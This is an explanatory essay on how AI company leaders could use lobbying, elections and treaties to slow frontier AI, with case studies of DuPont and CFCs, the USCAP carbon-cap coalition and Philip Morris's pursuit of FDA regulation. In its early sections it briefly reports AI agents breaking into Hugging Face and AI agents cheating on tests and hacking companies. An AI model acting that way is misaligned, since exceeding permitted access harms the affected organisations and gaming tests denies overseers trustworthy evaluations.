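# How AI company leaders could use politics to slow frontier AI development, and how well it has worked

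## What slowing frontier AI means, and the political means a company leader has

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Slowing frontier AI means deliberately reducing how fast these models become more capable. For years, mostly academics and critics of the industry asked for this. Since June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for it too, generally calling it "pacing", which means adjusting the speed of development to the state of the safeguards. They also hold that no company can slow the race by itself, so the question is political: what can the head of an AI company get legislators, officials, voters and rivals to do, and how much difference has that made so far?

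### What makes development fast

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes progress in AI mainly to computing power. He writes that over several years, models have grown more intelligent as developers scaled them to larger computers, and that even new algorithms tend to appear where computing power is plentiful. Research staff also matter, since they choose the experiments and interpret the results.

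The newest input is AI itself. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this overstates the real gain in productivity. On one narrow test, making the code that trains a small model run faster, Claude went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

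People still decide which problems to work on, and human review of all that code has become a bottleneck. If AI systems also took over these tasks, they could design and train their own successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects the pace of AI development would then depend almost entirely on computing power.

Restricting any of these inputs could slow development. Export rules on chips restrict access to computing power, and limits on how a company uses its own models restrict the AI help available for research. A rule about what the public may use doesn't directly restrict either input.

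### What "slowing" can mean

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an early argument for taking the idea seriously, Katja Grace counted several things as slowing: making less AI progress in general, shifting effort away from riskier work, and halting some category of work until strong confidence in its safety is possible. The proposals of 2026 are more concrete.

The mildest way to slow down is to delay the public release of a finished model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Any company can do this alone. A delay gives others time to prepare, but the developer can keep using the model in-house, including to build the next one. Anthropic has since addressed this with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines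 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Pausing a training run slows development earlier, before the model exists. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Both are unilateral pauses, in which one company halts work whatever its rivals do and needs nobody's permission. Anthropic thinks a unilateral pause would change who leads and accomplish much less than a joint one.

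Another way to slow frontier AI is a cap, an upper limit on how capable a model may be or on how much computing power may go into it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a cap on capability on November 30, 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company can cap its own models, but capping everyone's takes either a law or a pact among competitors. A pact to hold back output may violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out a scheme for developers to stop together when tests turn up dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought companies should pause in that event, though their answers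 didn't commit them to anything.

A licence requirement goes further, because a developer must get permission before it trains or releases a model. Only a government can impose one, because only a government can punish developers that go ahead without a licence. Pre-release review is weaker. Officials or an outside body test a model before the public can use it, and they may or may not have the power to stop its release. In April 2026, frontier developers still made the final decision on what to release and when, as Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

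The most ambitious form is an international agreement. According to Anthropic's essay, several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated might take the lead. OpenAI's leaders called in the same month for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

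Grace points out that countries sometimes hold back without any treaty. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans, though either might make a country more competitive. The comparison probably makes slowing AI look easier than it is, because cloning never had an industry nearly as large behind it. Roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on AI, according to the estimate in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

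### The political routes

For anything beyond its own models, a company has to move other people. Its leader has five main ways to try.

- Lobbying legislators. A leader can testify, meet members or offer them the outline of a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a frontier AI law with five elements, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.
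- Spending on elections. Companies and executives can give to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, or to other political groups. One such group on the AI safety side is Public First Action; in April 2026 Hashim's newsletter carried an article asking why it did not disclose all its donors.
- Warning officials about a model's dangers. Anthropic's disclosure of what Mythos could do pushed the Trump administration into the unfamiliar role of gatekeeper, in Axios's account.
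- Speaking to the public. Altman told a podcast audience in 2026 that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adjust.
- Funding outside safety bodies, or letting them in. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outside testers who get access much like an employee's.

The routes overlap in practice. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, although it reads like a staff petition. He said this on Capitol Hill, while describing his own talks with the White House.

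### A scale for results

Speeches are easy to count and say little about effect. A scale with five steps makes it possible to compare cases by what followed.

1. The public or officials pay attention.
2. Someone with the standing to do so makes a formal proposal, such as a bill or a draft agreement.
3. A rule is in force.
4. The rule in force can stop or delay a model.
5. The speed of development measurably changes.

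Most of the confusion in this area is between steps 3 and 4. A transparency law, which requires developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, reaches only step 3, because a developer that complies may still build whatever it likes. A binding limit, meaning a rule that carries a penalty and can block or delay training or release, reaches step 4. It gets no further if the authorities never use it, or if they delay a release while training continues as before. A case doesn't have to go through the steps in order. For example, a company that halts its own training run may change its own speed without any rule.

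Step 5 is the hardest to establish. One common measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability, based on the time a person would need. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven in the earlier trend. If the entire field paused for six weeks and then resumed at the same rate, the best model at any later date would handle tasks about a fifth shorter than it otherwise would have. That gap would be hard to tell from the ordinary unevenness of new releases. If only one company paused, the best model might come from another company, and the measure might not change at all.

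### Whether it would have happened anyway

If a chief executive calls for a law and it passes a year later, the call may not have caused it. Judging the executive's influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the executive had kept quiet, which nobody can observe.

The same event can alarm both a legislator and a chief executive, so a bill and a speech can arrive together without either causing the other. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, citing a run of reports about AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The same kind of news had moved the executives. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

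Companies also tend to endorse bills that are already likely to pass. Endorsing a bill at that stage has little downside, earns goodwill, and may give the company some say over the details. So when a bill passes, a company's endorsement is weak evidence that the company got it passed.

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, met a version of this problem and found a way around it. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, and railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had a motive to want the limits tight. Instead of asking what the railroads had said, Stigler compared the states:

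weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers) + *c* × (average length of rail haul) + *d* × (share of roads with a good surface)

He expected all three effects to be positive, because farmers wanted heavy trucks, railroads with long hauls faced less competition from them, and good roads could bear their weight. All three were, and the equation explained about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks across 48 states, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But he conceded that, for roads, the causation might run either way.

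AI offers far fewer than 48 comparable cases, only a few state laws and one Congress, so the tests of a company's influence are rougher. We can ask whether the bill existed before the executive spoke, whether its text changed after the company asked, and whether the company pushed for something legislators were not already inclined to do. A yes to either of the last two questions is stronger evidence of influence than any number of supportive quotations.

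### Regulatory capture

Stigler's paper is also the usual starting point for the charge of regulatory capture, which AI companies hear more than any other when they ask for rules. Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He did argue that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

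An industry may want rules that keep newcomers out more than it wants a subsidy, because the rules protect existing firms' gains, while a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

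Licensing frontier models restricts entry to the market, and a coordinated slowdown, accepted by several companies or countries together, limits output. Established firms might want both even if they thought AI perfectly safe. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they gain a lot from a favourable rule while the losses are spread thinly across everyone else. This doesn't require bribery or bad faith, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out, since agencies that lack expertise turn to the industry for it.

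Still, Stigler's thesis is too strong. A ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself allowed that some regulation is "thrust upon" an industry. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a more useful version, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which big companies can afford far more easily than small ones.

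A chief executive who asks for licences may sincerely believe that the models are dangerous and accept that a regulator could refuse his own. He may instead want to hold back start-ups that cannot afford the paperwork, or he may well have both motives, and the wording of his request would be the same in every case. His company's place in the race does not settle the question either. A slowdown can preserve a leader's position or give a laggard time to catch up, so a sceptic can find a selfish motive for almost anyone. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) draws attention to the timing of Anthropic's June essay, which appeared days after the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion.

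What a company gives up before any rule obliges it to, and whether the rule it wants would bind it as tightly as its rivals, are more informative. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because caution can also benefit the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that his advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of capture, and says Anthropic has lost revenue and part of its lead by being cautious. But he also says that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that rivals adopted some of those practices to compete for staff.

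## DuPont and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1986 the American chemical company DuPont, the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which it sold as Freon, came out in favour of an international limit on them. The Montreal Protocol set that limit in 1987, and within a decade world production of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%. This result ranks at the top of the five-step scale for results. It is the best-known case of an industry leader backing a binding limit on itself, but it is less clear how much DuPont contributed to the outcome.

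CFCs don't burn and aren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1985 DuPont had half of the US market and 27% of the world market, according to Smith (1998). CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of DuPont's sales. The patents had expired decades earlier, the industry had too many factories, and margins were low.

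### Promise and resistance, 1974 to 1985

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. At the time, nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

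DuPont responded by promising, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It also urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, while a spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

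Consumers turned against CFCs before the US government acted. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, and other companies followed. In 1978 the government banned most aerosol uses. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market.

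When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group of companies that made or used the chemicals. DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls and argued that any new controls should be international. For a few years, the politics favored DuPont. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes.

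### The turn of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". It alarmed the public, although scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict US rules were coming unless the industry acted. DuPont's senior managers agreed that production should not rise further. The Alliance announced in September 1986 that it accepted international controls, and DuPont published its own policy change immediately afterwards.

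DuPont asked for fairly little. In its statement, the company said it saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but that scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth, so a worldwide limit would be prudent. It wanted that limit set in a protocol to the Vienna Convention, a 1985 framework treaty on the ozone layer, and any further US rules to be consistent with the international ones. It also said substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if the incentives existed.

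That estimate strengthened the position of people who wanted much more than a limit on growth. The EPA and environmental groups pushed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

### What the Montreal Protocol required

Formal negotiations opened in December 1986. The US government sought a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community would support a cut of 20%. Benedick (2005), the former chief US negotiator, recalled in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that he had found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

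Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a compromise, on September 16, 1987. The text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each country's consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989. It then limited consumption to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production, with small allowances. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

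The Protocol calculated consumption by adding up, over all the chemicals in a group:

ozone-depleting potential × (production + imports − exports)

A chemical's ozone-depleting potential is a weight that reflects how much it damages the ozone layer. For example, a tonne of CFC-12 counted as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. Countries had to report their production, imports and exports every year.

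The Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, a member's exports to non-members counted against its own allowance. Members were also to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members, and to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals.

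### Leaving the business, 1988 to 1990

Early in 1988, three US senators wrote to remind DuPont of its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Then an international scientific group, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over some densely populated areas of the United States and Europe had already dropped by as much as 3% since 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. This was worse than scientists had expected. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On March 24, three weeks after Heckert's reply, DuPont called for a total phase-out.

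The announcement gave no end date, but Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon business, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company was aiming for the turn of the century. In June 1990 governments meeting in London adopted the same goal, a complete phase-out by 2000, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for it.

DuPont still resisted faster schedules at first. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. By 1991 its executives were encouraging the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and the US government later set a deadline of the end of 1995. DuPont was still making some CFCs that year, which it said was at the government's request, but it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986.

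### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it was following the science. This explanation fits 1988 quite well, since the company reversed itself within about a week of the panel's report. It fits 1986 less well, because the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute and DuPont itself was saying the uncertainties could take decades to resolve. European producers had access to the same research but kept resisting cuts.

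Fear of stricter US rules explains why DuPont and the Europeans differed. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, without proof that it did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, was in court with the EPA, which was under an order to decide on further CFC rules by a set date. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers on ozone, includes draft testimony from May 1987 in which the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, was to tell senators that the United States would consider acting alone if the talks failed.

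A rule that applied only to US companies would have let European rivals sell chemicals that DuPont could not, as the aerosol ban had, but a treaty would bind those rivals too. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the Protocol depended partly on assurances from US officials that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

They also argue that DuPont stood to profit from the phase-out. CFCs had become a poor business, and the substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies would compete and prices would be higher. According to documents in the same White House folder, a DuPont representative told an EPA panel that one leading substitute, now known as HFC-134a, would sell for $2 to $4 a pound, against about 70 cents for CFC-12. At those prices, DuPont could match its CFC-12 revenue by selling roughly a sixth to a third as many pounds, though each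 pound would cost more to make. The panel concluded that substitutes were slow to reach the market because nobody would pay more for them, and that only worldwide regulation could change this.

European producers suspected that DuPont had already secretly developed a substitute, but patent data suggest that companies were not hiding finished inventions. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the Protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the earlier period, or 135% under an alternative method. The increase was gradual, whereas hidden inventions should have produced a burst of patents right after the signing. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still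 had to test their toxicity, work out how to produce them and adapt equipment to use them.

DuPont's research spending also suggests that it did not go to Washington to create a market for substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, though Smith's figure of $3–4 million a year is far lower. The spending had dried up by the early 1980s. DuPont revived the programme in 1986, but until 1988 its spending on this research, relative to sales, was less than half the company-wide rate.

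The profits were uncertain too. Electronics companies, which bought some of DuPont's most profitable CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also harmed the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did.

So the threat of US-only rules probably best explains why DuPont wanted a treaty in 1986, and new evidence best explains the timing of its exit in 1988. Both decisions were much easier to accept because DuPont had the prospect of selling substitutes and only 2% of its sales was at stake.

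### How much credit DuPont deserves

The idea of a binding limit predated DuPont's support for one. The EPA had proposed wider controls six years before the company changed its mind, and governments had adopted the Vienna Convention one year before. The Montreal Protocol also went further than DuPont had asked. In 1986 the company wanted to limit growth, and even during the negotiations it maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts. The US government demanded deep cuts, and when some officials tried to abandon that demand in 1987, it survived only because President Reagan personally backed it.

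DuPont helped by weakening the opposition. Falkner credits it with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front. Its estimate that substitutes would take five years made it hard to argue that they were impossible, and American industry stayed out of the 1987 campaign against a strong treaty. This mattered, but some kind of treaty might well have passed anyway.

Maxwell and Briscoe go further and call DuPont's 1986 decision the critical moment in the controversy. Benedick considers science the critical factor, because without it nobody would have known there was a problem. Each account has a natural slant, since Benedick led the US delegation and Maxwell and Briscoe drew on interviews with DuPont officials. DuPont's influence was probably greater after 1987 than before. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so a full phase-out depended on chemical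 companies' willingness to invest in them, and governments and customers learned from DuPont's 1988 announcement that it was feasible.

### What made its support effective

Fewer than half a dozen major producers dominated the CFC business, so a change of position by the largest could split the industry. DuPont had a substitute to sell, and its customers could afford it because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. The treaty's trade penalties protected companies in member countries from being undercut by producers elsewhere. Factories made CFCs by the tonne, so governments could measure how much they produced.

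Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would not have such favourable conditions, and a coalition of US companies that later asked for a carbon cap had a much harder time. Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few leading producers, though some of the AI producers are in China. But it has no safer substitute that developers could sell instead of more capable models, no trade penalties for countries that refuse to slow down, and no measure of output as easy to check as a tonne of gas. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI develops faster and that holding back creates a more immediate competitive disadvantage.

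## Companies that asked for regulation: the US carbon cap and tobacco

In January 2007 DuPont again asked to be regulated. It joined nine other companies, including BP America, General Electric, Duke Energy and Caterpillar, and four environmental groups in calling for a national law to cut greenhouse gas emissions, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007). The group, called the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), wrote much of the plan for a law, but Congress never passed it. Philip Morris, the world's largest tobacco company, began asking for regulation in 2000 and got a law nine years later that gave it only part of what it wanted.

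### A carbon cap drafted with industry

USCAP wanted cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions for the year and issues allowances for that amount, each good for one ton. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare allowances to one that can't, and the government lowers the limit over time. Congress had adopted such a system for the pollution behind acid rain in 1990, and it had worked at a lower cost than expected. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) recounts that environmentalists hoped to repeat that success, and that the Senate had voted on broader carbon caps in 2003, 2005 and 2008. None came near the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

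Each USCAP member paid $100,000 a year and committed its chief executive to take part in the negotiations. After two years, 26 companies and five environmental groups published USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009). It called for US emissions to fall to 80–86% of their 2005 level by 2020, 58% by 2030 and 20% by 2050. The members could not agree on a single figure for 2020, so each was free to lobby for its preferred figure within the range.

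The Blueprint also included measures to make the cap cheaper for companies. They could use offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions that the cap doesn't cover, such as by protecting a forest abroad. Offsets would initially be limited to 2 billion tons a year, when total US emissions were roughly 7 billion tons. The allowances would be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the program, and USCAP wanted the government to initially give a significant portion of them to capped companies for free. It suggested that about 40% of the value go to local electricity and gas utilities, to hold down their customers' bills.

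Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used the Blueprint as a foundation for their climate bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). So USCAP influenced the text, though the idea of a carbon cap predated the coalition. In a May 2009 letter signed by 23 companies, USCAP (2009) urged the House energy committee to approve the bill but noted that individual members would keep seeking changes.

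The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. It would have cut emissions to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* records that 44 Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it, without whom it would have failed.

### How the coalition came apart

A company could belong to USCAP and also to a trade association that was fighting the bill. Skocpol argues that this gave companies an advantage in the bargaining, because they had another way to protect themselves if the deal went badly. The environmental groups were relying entirely on the deal, so they kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets.

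BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the coalition in February 2010. ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the House bill and the Senate proposals penalised American refineries and ignored the part natural gas could play, though it said it still wanted mandatory federal cuts. BP objected to concessions for the coal industry, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010). Lawmakers had made those concessions to win votes, but lost other supporters as a result.

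In the Senate, one compromise after another failed. By the end, no Republican senator would support any version of the bill, and some Democrats from coal and oil states would never have supported one. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

### What the lobbying did to the bill's chances

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how lobbying affected the bill. According to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. No other policy attracted as much between 2000 and 2016. US disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but give one total for all of them, so the amount for any single bill is an estimate.

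Meng and Rode did not rely on companies' own statements about whether they would gain or lose. They used a prediction market, where people were betting on whether the United States would enact a cap. The price of a bet gave a running estimate of the probability. They then looked at how each company's shares moved when that probability moved. In simplified form:

expected effect of the bill on a company's value = change in its share price due to the bill ÷ change in the bill's probability

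For example, if the bill's probability of passing rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell by 0.5% as a result, investors expected the bill to cut the company's value by 5%.

A company's lobbying spending was related to how much it stood to gain or lose. To estimate the effect of this spending, Meng and Rode combined a game-theoretic model, in which each company lobbies for its own benefit, with a standard model of how companies behave under a cap. They found that the expected winners outspent the expected losers but lobbied less effectively. Overall, lobbying cut the bill's chance of enactment from 55% to 42%, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC).

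Meng and Rode put the social cost of the lobbying at $60 billion. According to Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, not enacting the bill would cause an estimated $467 billion in climate damage worldwide, in 2018 dollars. The $60 billion is about 13% of that. It is an expected cost that accounts for the chance that the bill would have passed, and it depends on the price put on a ton of carbon.

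Heavy lobbying by companies that wanted the carbon cap was not enough to pass it. General Electric spent $53.7 million and the Californian utility PG&E $49.7 million, according to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. Both were founding members of USCAP and stood to gain from the bill. Meng and Rode suggest that the companies that stood to lose may have organised better or known more about how the bill would affect them, but their data could not show whether this was true. The Senate's rules probably also helped opponents, who needed only 41 votes to block the bill.

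The 13-point estimate relies on share prices, which show what a company stood to lose but not necessarily what it asked for. Duke Energy and Ford were among the biggest spenders of the companies that stood to lose, yet both belonged to USCAP and may have wanted gentler terms rather than the bill's defeat. The study also covers only publicly listed companies, which did about 86% of the spending, and omits private companies and campaign groups. Even with no lobbying, the bill's chance of passing in the model is only slightly better than even, so lobbying can't fully explain its failure.

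### Skocpol's explanation and the replies

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks USCAP misread the Republican Party. The coalition needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states would defect, and it expected its business members to bring in those votes. But the party had been moving to the right, and in the summer of 2009 Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress over the bill. Senator John McCain, who had sponsored carbon caps himself, backed away, as did other supposed allies. When advocates asked the White House for more help, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans".

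Skocpol compares the carbon cap campaign with the one for Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million, much of it on organising unions and community groups across the country. Those groups pressed Democrats to pass the health bill after it nearly failed that January, when a Republican won a Senate seat in Massachusetts. Climate donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on expert work, insider bargaining and vague television advertisements. Their opponents told families that energy could cost them up to $3,100 more a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

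Many of the bill's supporters blamed its failure on the recession, or on Obama for putting health care first. Skocpol answers that the health law passed in the same economy, and that health reformers had made almost identical complaints about Obama. This is a fair reply, but health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, while a carbon cap needed Republican votes too. A network that was good at pressuring Democrats might have done little to persuade a coal-state senator, let alone a Republican one.

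The climate campaigner Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, writing that getting a bill through Congress is at best half the work. He argued that a partial measure helps in health care, but that after so much delay a small price on carbon would achieve less than it would have a decade or two earlier. Anyone drafting a law to slow AI faces the same difficulty, because terms mild enough for the companies to accept may not slow it much.

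USCAP included some of the largest companies in America but could not represent the rest. DuPont had split an industry with fewer than half a dozen major producers, but almost every business uses energy. Many companies outside USCAP, such as FedEx, Boeing and Walmart, stood to lose from the bill and lobbied on it.

### Why Philip Morris wanted a regulator

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. After the ruling, Philip Morris began telling the public that it wanted regulation.

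In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone explained why the company came to support regulation, using internal files it had to release under a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states. They found that its main motive was to improve its reputation. Nearly half of Americans viewed the company unfavourably, which hurt its share price, political influence and employee morale. In the company's own polling, knowing that it supported FDA regulation cut the share of adults with an unfavourable view from 50% to 35%. A better image might also help it with juries.

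Its managers also thought some regulation was inevitable, and they expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a future Democratic one. DuPont had reasoned similarly about ozone in 1986.

Before explaining its position in detail, Philip Morris tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, and the company settled on messages about stability and predictability, and the claim that regulation would help ensure that only informed adults smoked. Its law firm drafted model legislation. One executive told *The Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it. At the time, the company's public relations firm was apparently preparing talking points and draft letters for the bill's sponsor.

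Other tobacco companies opposed the bills that Philip Morris liked, but their opposition doesn't prove that the bills were tough. A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because nobody would then think the effort was pro-tobacco.

The company's lobbying over specific clauses is better evidence of what it wanted than its public statements are. A 1965 law stopped states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packs, and courts had read it as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. When Senate staff considered repealing that protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill any such bill.

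In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stricter bill alongside the American Cancer Society and other leading health groups. The Senate supported it, but it failed in negotiations with the House. McDaniel and Malone suspected that the company had known this would happen. But Philip Morris kept supporting similar legislation until it passed, which counts against that suspicion. Few of the files date from after 2002, so they can't show why the company accepted tougher terms.

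### What the 2009 law did

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, by 307 to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate. Waxman sponsored it in the House, and Obama signed it four days before the House voted on the carbon cap. Its terms matched some, but not all, of what McDaniel and Malone found the company wanted around 2001.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | What the 2009 Act did |
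|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Regulate cigarettes as cigarettes, not medical devices | Created separate rules for tobacco |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | Let the FDA lower it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing | Gave taste no such protection |
| Pack warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required text and colour pictures on half of the front and back |
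| Words such as "light" | Keep them | Banned them unless the FDA gives permission |
| Reduced-risk products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Made the FDA weigh the effect on the whole population, including non-smokers |

The Act also forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or make them available only by prescription. It banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but let the FDA decide later whether to ban menthol, by far the most popular flavour. It restricted free samples and brand sponsorship of sports and concerts. A product introduced after February 15, 2007 needs the FDA's permission, which is easier to get if the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to an older one.

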